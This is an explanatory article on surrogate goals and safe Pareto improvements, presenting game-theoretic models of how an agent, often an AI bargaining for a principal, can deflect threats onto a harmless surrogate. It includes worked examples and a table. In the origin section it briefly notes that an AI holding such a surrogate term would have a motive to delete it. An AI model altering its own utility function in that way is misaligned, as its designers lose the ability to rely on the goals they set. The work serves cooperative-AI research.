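# Incentive and Credibility Problems in Adopting Surrogate Goals

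## What a surrogate goal is and what has to go right

A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent deliberately comes to care about, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten that instead of what the agent originally valued. The idea comes from research on conflict between AI systems, where the agent is usually an AI that bargains for a person or an institution, but it also applies to agents that aren't AIs. It requires a party that may receive threats (the threatened agent), a party that may make them (the threatener), and a way for the threatened agent to change what it cares about and let others know. The original goal is whatever the threatened agent, or the person it acts for, cared about beforehand.

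### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

In the sense relevant to surrogate goals, a threat is a conditional promise to harm someone unless they concede, made by someone who would otherwise have no wish to do the harm. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats from warnings. A country that says it will fight if attacked is giving a warning, because it is only describing its own incentives. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents of wages is making a threat, because the strike would hurt the union too and the union has no incentive to carry it out, either before or after the employer refuses. The union does have an incentive to commit itself to striking, since the raise is won by the threat rather than the strike.

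A surrogate goal can help against threats but not against ordinary harm. A threatener chooses a particular harm only because the victim minds it, so changing what the victim minds can change the choice. A thief who wants the silver, by contrast, will take it whatever the owner claims to care about.

If threateners could never bind themselves, threats would hardly matter. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI gives the standard analysis. In a one-off encounter, a rational threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat once the target has refused. The target knows this, so the threat is not credible. It becomes credible when the threatener has a reputation to keep up, has removed its own option of backing down, or is willing to accept a loss to punish someone. People are often willing to do this. In experiments with the ultimatum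 game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players typically refuse unfair splits.

Even a binding threat need not end in harm. The target can give in if it knows that the threatener is bound, and the threatener has no reason to make the threat if it knows that the target will never give in. Harm comes when the two sides misjudge each other's resolve. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives two main ways this can happen even between rational parties. One is private information. A country that doesn't know how much its rival dreads a war may press on because it thinks the rival is likely enough to give in to make the risk worth taking, and sometimes the rival doesn't give in and war follows.

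The other is incompatible commitments. Schelling imagined parties who bargain by letter, where signing a letter binds the writer at once but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If a buyer commits to paying at most $16,000 for a house, and the seller commits to accepting at least $19,000 before the buyer's letter arrives, there is no sale, even if the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, describes a modern version in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. Clifton points out that better commitment technology does not remove this problem, since agents will still sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to.

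So the bad case is when the target refuses to give in to a threat and the threatener carries it out. Surrogate goals remedy only this case.

### Alice and the platinum sphere

The usual illustration comes from Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might therefore tell her that he will kill her unless she pays him. Let U be Alice's utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is by her lights. She adds a term V, which puts a heavy penalty on the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Her new utility function is

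U′ = U + V

Alice still cares about everything in U, including staying alive and having money. But if V carries enough weight, Bob can now threaten to make the sphere unless she pays. Suppose she refuses and he makes it. Judged by U′, this is a catastrophe. It has to be, because otherwise the threat wouldn't influence her and Bob would go back to threatening her life. Judged by U, Alice is fine and the sphere is just a piece of platinum.

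Bob's threat to kill her is a default threat, meaning a threat against the original goal. His threat to make the sphere is a surrogate threat. Deflection happens when he chooses to make the surrogate threat when he would otherwise have made the default one.

Alice may still lose her money, as Baumann says explicitly. Suppose she gives in to a threat with probability p, and that, measured by U, she loses c if she concedes and h if the default threat is carried out. Her expected loss is pc + (1 − p)h when Bob threatens her life, and pc when he threatens to make the sphere and she responds in the same way. The surrogate goal therefore reduces her expected loss by (1 − p)h, all of it from the occasions when she refuses. This reduction can be large even when refusals are rare if h is death or something worse, but it is very small if h is modest and she nearly always gives in. Baumann leaves the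 loss of resources through extortion, and the danger of making a malicious agent richer, to other measures that Alice could use alongside the surrogate goal.

Bob gains g if Alice concedes, which happens with probability p, and loses k by carrying out the threat if she does not. A threat is therefore worth pg − (1 − p)k to him. If p and k are the same for both targets, threatening the sphere is worth as much to him as threatening the other target.

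The Center on Long-Term Risk calls keeping p the same "concession equivalence", meaning that the threatened agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener as much to execute. Keeping k the same depends on choosing the right surrogate. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Someone who wants a business owner out of the local market threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business. The owner has told an AI agent, which makes the decisions, to mind the burning of $100 exactly as much as $100 spent on hostile advertisements. Either threat would cost the threatener $100 to carry out, but only the advertisements would hurt the business.

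Baumann calls a change of goals threatener-neutral if it doesn't affect how attractive threats are to make, threatener-friendly if it makes them more attractive, and threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive. The sphere could easily be threatener-friendly, since death threats are illegal and making platinum spheres is not. It could also become threatener-hostile if all the platinum were in use elsewhere. Baumann wants surrogate goals to be as close to neutral as possible, because a friendly one helps extortionists gain resources and a hostile one gives them a reason to punish agents for adopting it. That punishment would fall on the original goal, which is all the agent cares about while it is still deciding. Baumann does not consider this a decisive argument against hostile measures, such as a firm commitment never to give in, but suggests that it might make sense to adopt a surrogate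 goal first, so that any punishment for the tougher measures falls on the surrogate.

Neutrality also has a practical advantage. Someone who tried to buy off a threatener with a fixed payment would have to set the price by estimating how the confrontation would otherwise have gone. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a surrogate goal makes this estimate unnecessary, because the agent keeps bargaining as it would have anyway.

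Non-interference requires that the surrogate goal not change the agent's behaviour when no threat is present. The spheres have a peculiar diameter because platinum spheres of that size do not normally turn up, so Alice can ignore them. Baumann also suggests a dormant version, in which Alice minds a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. That would guarantee non-interference, but Alice would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade, which is quite difficult.

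### Delegation and safe Pareto improvements

People cannot easily rewrite their own utility functions. Baumann mentions strong reactions to burning a flag or a holy book as a possible human example of a surrogate goal, with the flag standing in for the country's success, but calls the comparison debatable. It is easier to imagine a person giving the new goal to a representative, which is a human or AI agent that bargains on behalf of a principal. The designers of an AI representative could include a surrogate goal from the start.

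Schelling had already noted that such a go-between can carry instructions that are visible to the other side and hard to change, and that it can have incentives of its own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A representative with a surrogate goal would combine these features, since it would itself want to prevent the sphere even though its principal would never have to care about platinum.

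*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a case in which both sides use representatives. Two countries want the same stretch of desert, where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. By default the commissions can send armies, and if both send them with orders to annex the land, a devastating war follows. The parliaments could instead instruct the commissions to raise no army, to make any claim by sending only the country's leader, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as just as bad as the war. The commissions would then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should arguably resolve it in the same way, but a conflict would now involve only the two leaders making competing claims. Each parliament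 has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise one country could gain by sending an army against an unarmed rival.

Both this arrangement and Alice's sphere belong to a wider class called safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off and some better off, whatever strategies they started with. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's formal version, Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the modified game that the principals tell their representatives to play, and Π gives the outcome that the representatives reach in any game. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty for every principal, where u measures outcomes by the principals' own original preferences. This version relies mainly on two assumptions about the representatives: they never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent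 does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to predict Π(Γ). Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate why this matters with the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves. If both players expect to get their way, no fixed compromise looks like an improvement to both of them. An SPI replaces every possible outcome with one that is at least as good for everyone, so they can agree to it even if they disagree about what would have happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a one-sided surrogate goal as an approximate SPI, since the threatener may demand slightly more when the surrogate threat is a little easier to carry out.

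### Origin of the idea

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the organisation's overview page, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann, who credits a conversation with Oesterheld, introduced the term in the 2017 blog post about Alice and the sphere. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer then formalised the idea in work that first appeared in conference proceedings in 2021. The Effective Altruism Foundation points to a related idea from 1990, which Raub called "preference adaptation": changing one's preferences to make cooperation possible in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

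Yudkowsky (2017) independently reached a similar idea in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, while thinking about outcomes worse than human extinction. The article describes an AI with the utility function U = V + W, where V stands for true human values and W treats the appearance of a particular number on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. Extortionists would then threaten to write the number. W would also guard against accidents. If a hardware error flipped the sign of the whole function, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper instead of minimising human values. Yudkowsky rejected the device because the AI would have a motive to delete W.

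### The conditions

The definition of an SPI only covers what happens if the representatives play the new game as they would have played the old one. They might not, and a threatener might not go along with the change. For the sphere to protect Alice once everyone responds to it, several conditions must hold.

- Bob has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. He reacts to what he thinks she values, and if he takes the sphere for a ruse he will threaten her life as before. Baumann argues that this leaves her no worse off than she was, because U is still part of U′. But Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, also finds a conflict with non-interference: an agent that never spends anything on preventing spheres gives observers little reason to think that it minds them.
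- Bob has to prefer the sphere as a target. If Alice cares equally about both threats and they cost Bob the same, he is merely indifferent, and an indifferent threatener may still pick the default threat. He may also know things about his own costs that Alice does not.
- Bob must not threaten more often, or demand more, because the sphere is there. Otherwise Alice could lose more through extra concessions than she saves on executed threats, and end up worse off than if she had done nothing.
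- Alice must not toughen. Once a refusal costs the original goal nothing, whoever sets her bargaining policy has a reason to lower p. If Bob sees this coming, a surrogate threat is worth less to him than a default threat, and he has a reason to go back to threatening her life.
- The goal has to last. After the change Alice sincerely dreads the sphere, and one way to avoid threats about spheres is to stop caring about them, or to protect the sphere with yet another surrogate goal.

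## When a threatener would choose the surrogate target

Suppose both sides know what every threat would cost and how the threatened agent would respond to it, and the threatener carries out its threat if the agent refuses. The threatener then makes whichever type of threat is worth more to it, so whether a surrogate goal deflects threats depends mostly on that comparison.

### The threatener's comparison

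As before, g is what a concession is worth to the threatener. The chance of a concession and the cost of execution may now differ between the two targets, so let them be p₀ and k₀ for a default threat and pₛ and kₛ for a surrogate threat. The two threats are worth

default: p₀g − (1 − p₀)k₀

surrogate: pₛg − (1 − pₛ)kₛ

and the surrogate threat is worth more than the default threat by

(pₛ − p₀)(g + k₀) + (1 − pₛ)(k₀ − kₛ)

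The threatener prefers the surrogate target when this sum is positive. The term with pₛ − p₀ reflects the difference in how often the agent gives in. Its multiplier is g + k₀ because an extra concession gives the threatener what it demanded and spares it the loss from carrying out the threat. The term with k₀ − kₛ reflects the difference in what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, which it does only when the agent refuses.

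*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) defines the "vulnerability" of a goal as a single number that combines how much the target cares about the goal, how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, and how severely third parties would punish it. If both vulnerabilities are known, the threatener targets the surrogate only when it is more vulnerable than the original goal. A companion model in *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) assumes that the surrogate is perfectly credible and that the two goals differ only in the threatener's payoff from carrying out the threat. The threatener chooses the surrogate if that payoff is strictly higher for the surrogate. Otherwise, even in a tie, it threatens the original goal, which is the outcome the surrogate is meant to prevent.

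Take the business owner whose AI agent minds the burning of $100 as much as $100 spent on hostile advertisements. Suppose the owner's departure from the local market is worth $500 to the threatener and the agent gives in 40% of the time. A threat to run the advertisements is worth

0.4 × $500 − 0.6 × $100 = $140

If the agent is exactly concession-equivalent, a threat to burn $100 is also worth $140 to the threatener. The threatener is therefore indifferent between the two threats, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, and the surrogate goal protects the owner only when the threatener happens to choose burning. Even a small inconvenience, such as having to find out that the agent has a surrogate goal, could make the threatener choose advertisements instead.

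This comparison has to include all of the threatener's costs. Hostile advertisements might lead to a lawsuit, while burning one's own money usually doesn't, so two threats with the same upfront price can differ in total cost.

### Breaking the tie

One remedy is to make the surrogate threat slightly less costly for the threatener to execute, without changing the agent's response. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines α-concession-equivalence to mean that the agent responds to a surrogate threat as it would to a default threat that costs the threatener α times as much to execute. Exact equivalence is therefore α = 1. The agenda uses "concession-equivalent", without the α, for a ratio very slightly above 1, which is enough to break the tie between the two threats.

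With a ratio of 1.25, the agent responds to the burning of $80 as it would to $100 of advertisements. The surrogate threat is now worth

0.4 × $500 − 0.6 × $80 = $152

and the advertisements are still worth $140. The threatener gains $12 on average by switching, which is the $20 discount times the 60% chance of having to pay. If the agent refuses, the threatener is $20 better off than it would have been and the owner suffers no hostile advertisements. The discount might also affect how often threats come or how much threateners demand, but if it is tiny there is little for them to exploit.

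Baumann notes that, without private information, the agent needs to make only an infinitesimally small concession in how vulnerable it is to threats. In the example, where costs are known, a ratio of 1.01 would be enough, since burning $99.01 is cheaper than spending $100.

The agenda also uses a larger ratio to compensate a threatener who isn't sure that the agent will respond to surrogate threats as promised. The required ratio rises quickly with doubt. Suppose the threatener is 95% confident that the surrogate goal is genuine, and expects no concession if it is fake. The perceived chance of a concession falls from 40% to 38%, and the threatener prefers the surrogate threat to the advertisements only if carrying it out costs less than about $80.65, a ratio of roughly 1.24. At 90% confidence, the ratio has to exceed 1.6. Below 70%, no ratio is enough, because the threatener would prefer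 the advertisements even if the surrogate threat cost nothing to carry out.

In its introduction, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a surrogate goal more simply, as one that a successor agent cares about slightly more than the original goal. This has much the same effect as a discount, since an agent that minds the burning slightly more will respond the same way to a threat that is slightly easier to carry out. The difference should be small, because if the surrogate outcome is the worst possible event, as in Arbital's version, the AI has a reason to concede almost anything to prevent it.

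The other remedy leaves the surrogate threat as it is and makes the default threat less rewarding. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one could commit the agent to be slightly or much less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. Suppose the owner's agent still concedes to 40% of threats to burn $100 but to only 38% of threats to run advertisements. The advertisements are then worth

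0.38 × $500 − 0.62 × $100 = $128

while burning the money is worth $140, as before. A cut of two percentage points has given the threatener the same $12 reason to switch as a 20% discount did. It also has an advantage in terms of neutrality. The discount raises the value of the threatener's best option from $140 to $152, which makes it mildly threatener-friendly. Conceding less to default threats leaves the best option at $140, so a threatener who understands the arrangement is neither better nor worse off than before the owner adopted a surrogate goal.

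A threatener may ignore the surrogate, perhaps out of incompetence, and the agent then responds to an ordinary threat with a policy that its principal would not otherwise have chosen. Suppose conceding by leaving the market would cost the owner $700 and the threatened advertisements would cost $2,000 in lost trade, but the owner normally concedes only 40% of the time to avoid encouraging extortion. The owner's expected loss from an advertising threat is $1,480 under this normal policy and $1,506 if the agent concedes 38% of the time. The extra $26 is a small price for deflecting all other threateners to the surrogate. If the agent instead concedes to only 10% of advertising threats, the expected loss rises to $1,870. A threatener who knew about this policy would not threaten advertisements at all, because the threat would be worth −$40 to them, but the policy can't deter someone who is unaware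 of it. When the costs are known, a small cut in the concession rate is enough to make an informed threatener prefer the surrogate, so there is little reason to risk a large cut.

Oesterheld and colleagues implemented the version in which the agent responds to surrogate and default threats in the same way. They thought this would be the harder behaviour to produce, and that their methods could easily be extended to make the agent give in less to default threats.

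Whichever remedy the agent uses, the surrogate has to remain the better target as circumstances change. Baumann's example of such a change is mining technology that makes platinum spheres easy to produce. Circumstances also differ between threateners. Baumann therefore suggests choosing a surrogate whose vulnerability varies with circumstances in nearly the same way as the original goal's, or even a "surrogate goal function" that assigns a suitable surrogate to every environment.

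Burning money is fairly well suited to this, since the threatener can always burn the sum that the default threat would have cost. But the agent needs to know what the default threat would have been, or it can't tell how seriously to take a threat to burn a given sum. In one of the test scenarios by Oesterheld and colleagues, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. The owner knows roughly what it would cost the company to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, so burning that sum can be treated like spreading the rumours.

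Baumann also considers leaving the details open, so that Alice cares about whatever surrogate she would choose if she could work everything out. But a threatener can't threaten an outcome that nobody has identified, so it may go back to threatening the original goal unless it can work out which surrogate Alice would choose, or expects to be able to later.

### Threatening both goals at once

The threatener could also threaten both goals at once. This is easiest when the surrogate goal overlaps with the original. For example, if Alice's surrogate goal is to prevent murder, Bob can threaten both that goal and her survival with a single death threat. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate goal to be as orthogonal to the original as possible, meaning that harming one does not harm the other.

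Orthogonality prevents Bob from getting both harms for the price of one, but he might still be willing to pay for both. Baumann notes that it isn't enough for Alice to care more about the sphere than about her life, because Bob may want to make the threat as large as he can. In the business example, suppose the threatener announces that it will run $100 of advertisements and also burn $100, and that this raises the chance of a concession from 40% to 60%. The combined threat is worth

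0.6 × $500 − 0.4 × $200 = $220

compared with $140 for burning $100 alone. In fact, any chance of concession above about 49% would make the combination worthwhile. When the agent refuses, the advertisements run and the surrogate goal has protected nothing.

Baumann's remedy is a continuous, unbounded surrogate. For example, Alice could mind a sphere more the larger it is, with no upper limit. Bob could then raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere, without adding a death threat. If the surrogate were binary, so that Alice minded only whether a sphere of a certain size existed, Bob could escalate after threatening to make one only by threatening something else she cares about. The same problem would arise with a surrogate that gets worse with size only up to some limit, once Bob's threat reached that limit.

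The threatener can also threaten to burn more money. If the agent treats $200 burned like $100 burned together with $100 of advertisements, both threats are worth $220 and the threatener is indifferent again, so the tie-breaker has to work for large threats too. If the cost ratio of 1.25 applies at every size, burning $160 has the same effect on the agent as $200 of advertisements, whereas a mixture with $100 of advertisements has to include $80 of burned money. The pure surrogate threat is then worth $236 and the mixture $228. Under these assumptions, a threatener who escalates would still choose the pure surrogate threat, at least as long as they have more money to burn. Baumann says only that a continuous, unbounded surrogate might be safer than a binary one.

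### Harm that the threatener can use

All these calculations assume that carrying out the default threat is a pure loss for the threatener. If the threatener benefits from the harmful act, k₀ is smaller than it looks and may even be negative.

Bandits who stop a caravan might threaten to shoot the guards unless they hand over the goods. If the bandits have no wish to kill anyone, the caravan could in principle commit to treating toy guns like real ones, resisting just as often when the bandits carry toys. This might deflect the threat of being shot, but not the robbery itself, because the bandits want the goods.

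Many cases lie in between. The threatener in the business example wants the owner out of the local market, so it is probably a competitor, and advertisements that drive away the owner's customers may bring some of them to the threatener. Suppose they bring in $30 of profit. The net cost of running them is then $70 instead of $100, and the threat is worth $158. The surrogate threat of burning $80 is worth only $152 to the threatener, so the owner's offer to take it equally seriously no longer succeeds. The owner could fix this by setting the price of the surrogate below $70. But if the advertisements earned more than they cost, the competitor would want to run them after a refusal anyway, and would prefer threatening to run them even to a surrogate threat that cost nothing to execute.

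Harm can also be useful to the threatener because of what it makes possible afterwards. Baumann imagines someone in a fight who claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. An opponent who believed this would still have a reason to punch, because a punch, unlike a tap, has some chance of knocking the person unconscious and leaving them unable to fight back. The threatened agent would have to find a surrogate that gives the opponent the same advantage, and Baumann thinks such effects are generally hard to simulate credibly.

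In the caravan example, real bullets remove guards from the fight, so guards hit by a toy dart would have to lie still on the ground until the robbery was over. They would survive, which is the point of the arrangement, but they would have to let the bandits take the goods. If the bandits doubt that the guards would do this, real guns remain the better choice for them. The more a threat works by disabling its target, the more real power the target has to give up to make a substitute equally useful to the threatener.

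### Several people who care about the same thing

Another difficulty arises when several agents care about the same outcome. Baumann supposes that Alice has relatives who also don't want her to die, and that each adopts a surrogate goal unrelated to hers. Threatening to make her sphere would put pressure only on Alice, since her relatives don't care about platinum, whereas threatening to kill her would put pressure on the whole family.

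Suppose the family has four members, each able to pay $500, and the chance of a concession is 40% whether Bob threatens one person or all of them together. Suppose also, unrealistically, that killing Alice would cost Bob $100, the same as bringing about any one surrogate outcome. A threat to kill her is worth 0.4 × $2,000 − 0.6 × $100 = $740, while a threat to make her sphere is worth $140. Even if Bob threatened all four surrogates separately, he would expect only $560, because he would have to be ready to carry out four threats instead of one. Each surrogate looks adequate if we consider only its owner, but Bob still does best by threatening Alice's life. Baumann claims only that threatening a whole family may be more attractive, depending on the circumstances.

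Giving everyone the same surrogate does not always solve the problem either. If two people's original goals overlap only partly, a shared surrogate exposes each to threats that would otherwise have mainly targeted the other. A distant cousin who would not have paid much to save Alice might now lose money whenever someone threatens to make a sphere. If a threatener prefers to deal with people one at a time, a surrogate that involves all of them may again be a less attractive target than their original goals.

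Baumann's proposal is to match surrogates to original goals by an isometric mapping, which is a mapping that preserves distances. If d measures how far apart two goals are, and f assigns a surrogate to each original goal, then for any two goals a and b

d(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b)

People's surrogate goals differ about as much as their original goals do. For example, if everyone minded the creation of a particular sphere as much as they mind Alice dying, her parents would dread the sphere, a cousin would mildly dislike it, and strangers would ignore it. A threat to make the sphere would then pressure the same people as a threat to kill her, and to the same degree.

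For this to work, all the agents have to use the same mapping, and Baumann sees no obvious way to make that happen. Surrogates are arbitrary by design, so nothing about Alice's survival suggests one sphere over another. Agents can easily end up with different surrogates, for instance by basing them on long random numbers. To choose the same one without communicating, they would need some kind of Schelling point, an option that each agent picks because it stands out and they expect the others to pick it too.

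Even if they all knew the mapping, some might not want to follow it. A less common surrogate might attract fewer threats, so its owner would waste fewer resources responding to them. In Alice's family, a brother who chose his own sphere would no longer feel any pressure when Bob threatened to make hers. If enough relatives did this, Bob would again do better by threatening Alice's life, which the brother still cares about. Baumann also mentions the opposite temptation, to join a widely shared surrogate whose other holders are powerful enough to prohibit threats against it. It is unclear which incentive would be stronger, and Baumann thinks answering this requires a better understanding of threats among many agents than anyone has yet.

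## What deflection costs when the parties are uncertain

When both sides know every cost, a tiny discount is enough to make the surrogate the better target. But a threatener usually knows its own costs better than its target does. The business owner may not know how many customers the hostile advertisements would bring a competitor, so a small discount on burning money may not be enough. A bigger discount would be more likely to work, but it would also strengthen the threatener's bargaining position. Baumann calls this a trade-off and wrote two short models of it in 2019. In one, the threatener has private information about its costs, and in the other, it is unsure how vulnerable each goal is.

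### A threatener with private costs

Baumann's model of private information begins with a game in two stages. Bob threatens Alice to get something worth R. If Alice gives in, she loses R and he gains R. If she refuses, Bob decides whether to carry out his threat. If he does, Alice loses T and he loses C, and if he backs down, neither gains or loses anything. T is larger than both R and C.

If C is positive and Alice knows it, the threat isn't credible, so she refuses and he backs down. To allow for credible threats, Baumann replaces Bob's payoff of −C with θ, a number that Bob knows and Alice doesn't. It can be positive, for example if Bob's reputation would gain more than the act would cost him. Bob carries out the threat if θ is at least zero, so Alice gives in when

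R < P(θ ≥ 0) · T

where P(θ ≥ 0) is the probability that Bob means it. If T is 100 and this probability is 5%, she will pay up to 5 and refuse any larger demand. One refusal in twenty then ends in harm, even though neither of them has made a mistake.

Suppose Alice has a surrogate goal. Bob's payoff from carrying out a threat is θO against the original goal and θS against the surrogate, and he knows both numbers. Alice loses T, measured by the original goal, if he carries out a default threat and nothing if he carries out a surrogate threat. Baumann assumes the surrogate is perfectly credible, so Bob threatens it whenever θS > θO.

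Let p be the probability that Bob carries out his threat (in earlier formulas, p was the probability that Alice gives in). Without a surrogate, Alice expects to lose pT from executed threats. The surrogate saves her this loss whenever Bob prefers it as a target, so her expected gain is

p · T · P(θS > θO)

The drawback is that Bob can demand more if he has a threat that is easier for him to carry out. Baumann estimates how much more with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for how two parties might settle. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, measured from a "disagreement point" that represents what happens if they fail to agree. Here the disagreement point is −αT for Alice and −αC for Bob, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how credible the threat is. (It is unrelated to the α in α-concession-equivalence, which is a ratio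 of costs.) If Alice pays R, she is better off than at the disagreement point by αT − R, and Bob is better off by αC + R. The product

(αT − R)(αC + R)

is largest when its derivative with respect to R is zero:

(αT − R) − (αC + R) = 0

R = α(T − C)/2

For example, if T = 100, C = 20 and α = 0.5, Alice pays 20. If carrying out the threat cost Bob only 10, she would pay 22.5. The Center on Long-Term Risk allows for a slight increase in demands when a surrogate threat costs slightly less to carry out. Here, Alice's payment rises by α/2 for each unit that Bob's cost falls.

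If Bob switches to the surrogate, his payoff from execution rises by θS − θO and Alice pays α(θS − θO)/2 more. If he doesn't switch, she pays the same as before. Her expected bargaining loss is therefore

α · E[(θS − θO)⁺] / 2

where E is the average and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

Baumann, who is mainly interested in the qualitative behaviour, says the right disagreement point is debatable. The two halves of the calculation are also in some tension, because parties who always reach the Nash agreement never carry out a threat. It seems best to treat the gain and the loss as rough estimates, the gain of what Alice saves when bargaining fails and the loss of what she loses when it succeeds.

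### The price of more deflection

In Baumann's example, θO and θS are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of θO is set to 0 for convenience, and the mean of θS is μ, which measures how threatener-friendly the surrogate is. The difference X = θS − θO then has mean μ and variance 2, which gives

P(X > 0) = Φ(μ/√2)

E[X⁺] = μ · Φ(μ/√2) + e^(−μ²/4)/√π

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table shows the results for p = 0.05 and α = 0.5, first when the threatened harm is very large compared with the variation in Bob's private costs (T = 100) and then when it is only twice as large (T = 2).

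| μ | Chance of deflection | E[X⁺] | Bargaining loss | Net gain, T = 100 | Net gain, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 2.36 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 3.50 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | 0.51 | 4.09 | −0.42 |

Alice loses something even at μ = 0, when the surrogate is no more attractive than the original goal on average. This is because Bob knows his own costs and switches only when he benefits.

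When T is 100, Alice loses 5 on average to executed threats without a surrogate, so a lot of deflection is worthwhile. The best value of μ is about 2.65, which deflects 97% of threats and leaves a net gain of 4.18. When T is 2, she loses only 0.1 on average without a surrogate, and all three surrogates in the table make her worse off. If one standard deviation of the threatener's private costs is $20, then T = 100 corresponds to advertisements that would cost a business $2,000 in lost trade, and T = 2 to a harm of $40. The figures for T = 2 are rougher, because a normal distribution can easily produce costs greater than T, which Baumann's assumptions rule out.

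In this model, a surrogate goal is mainly useful against threats of very large harm. For Alice to break even, T has to be at least 5.6 at μ = 0 and at least 11.1 at μ = 2.

### Whether some surrogate is always worthwhile

Baumann remarks that, depending on T, p and α, there may be no degree of threatener-friendliness at which a surrogate goal is worth adopting. The last column of the table might seem to confirm this, but it leaves out surrogates that are less attractive to Bob than the original goal. Alice's net gain can be written as

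P(X > 0) · [pT − (α/2) · E(X | X > 0)]

where E(X | X > 0) is how much Bob prefers the surrogate, on average, in the cases where he chooses it. With normal distributions, this average shrinks towards zero as μ becomes very negative. Hardly any threateners choose such a hostile surrogate, and those who do prefer it only slightly, so they gain almost no bargaining power. The expression in brackets must eventually become positive. Strictly speaking, then, there is always a worthwhile surrogate in Baumann's own example.

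The surrogate may not be worth much, however. With T = 2, the net gain is positive only if μ is below about −4.24, and such a surrogate deflects at most about one threat in 740. The largest possible net gain is roughly 0.000003, so almost any cost of setting up the surrogate would exceed it.

The result also depends on how quickly the tails of the normal distribution fall off. If X instead has a Laplace distribution with the same variance, its tails are exponential, and E(X | X > 0) never falls below 1, however hostile the surrogate is. With p = 0.05, α = 0.5 and T below 5, the net gain is negative for every μ, so Baumann's remark is correct in this case without qualification.

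### If Bob decides only after a refusal

These calculations keep p and α fixed as μ changes. This makes sense if Bob commits before Alice answers, since his private costs then no longer affect whether he follows through, but less sense in the two-stage game, where he decides after she refuses. Threateners who would carry out a default threat in that game have an unusually high θO, and they are also the least likely to find the surrogate more attractive.

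Suppose that 5% of threateners have a θO high enough that they would carry out a default threat. At μ = 0, only 2.5% of these dangerous threateners would choose the surrogate, compared with 50% of all threateners. The shares are 16% and 76% at μ = 1, and 48% and 92% at μ = 2. Most of the threats that the surrogate deflects are bluffs, which would not have harmed Alice.

A friendlier surrogate also makes threats more credible. Suppose again that T is 100 and that Alice, who minds the surrogate outcome as much as the original harm, uses the same rule for deciding when to give in. Before she had a surrogate goal, she refused to pay more than 5. At μ = 0, about 10% of the threateners who choose the surrogate would carry out their threat, so she would pay them up to 10. At μ = 1 she would pay up to 33, and at μ = 2 up to 68. These increases are far larger than the bargaining losses in the table,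 and can be far larger than the 5 she could save on average by avoiding every executed default threat.

This happens because a discount of μ = 2 is so large in this game that most threateners would profit from carrying out the threat, whereas without the discount most would regret it. Offering a generous discount is therefore a bad way to make a surrogate goal work against threateners who can't commit in advance.

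Making θO and θS more similar would give the same chance of deflection with a smaller bargaining loss. They are independent in Baumann's example, but they needn't be in practice. A shortage of cash makes a threatener reluctant to spend $100 on either advertisements or a bonfire, which affects both payoffs equally, whereas fear of a lawsuit affects only the payoff from the advertisements. If the correlation between the two payoffs is ρ, the standard deviation of X is √(2(1 − ρ)), and the bargaining loss for any given chance of deflection shrinks in proportion. A correlation of 0.75 halves the loss. A correlation of 0.99 reduces it to a tenth, so that a 92% chance of deflection requires μ = 0.2 instead of μ = 2, and Alice loses 0.05 instead of 0.51.

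Similarity also solves most of the problem with threateners who decide after a refusal. With a correlation of 0.99 and μ = 0.2, about 90% of the dangerous threateners would choose the surrogate, and the most Alice would pay rises only from 5 to about 7.5. As the correlation approaches 1, the necessary concession shrinks toward zero. This is a strong reason to follow Baumann's advice to match the surrogate's vulnerability to the original goal's.

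### A threatener who is unsure about the target

Bob may also be uncertain about Alice. He has always known people who fear death, but he has probably never met anyone who fears platinum spheres, so he may struggle to judge how much a sphere would pressure her.

Baumann's other model is about this kind of uncertainty. It represents Bob's estimates of how vulnerable the initial goal and the surrogate goal are by two random variables, Xᵢ and Xₛ. U(x) is now Bob's utility from threatening a goal with vulnerability x, and it always increases with x. Both sides know how uncertain his estimates are. He threatens the surrogate only if

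E[U(Xₛ)] > E[U(Xᵢ)]

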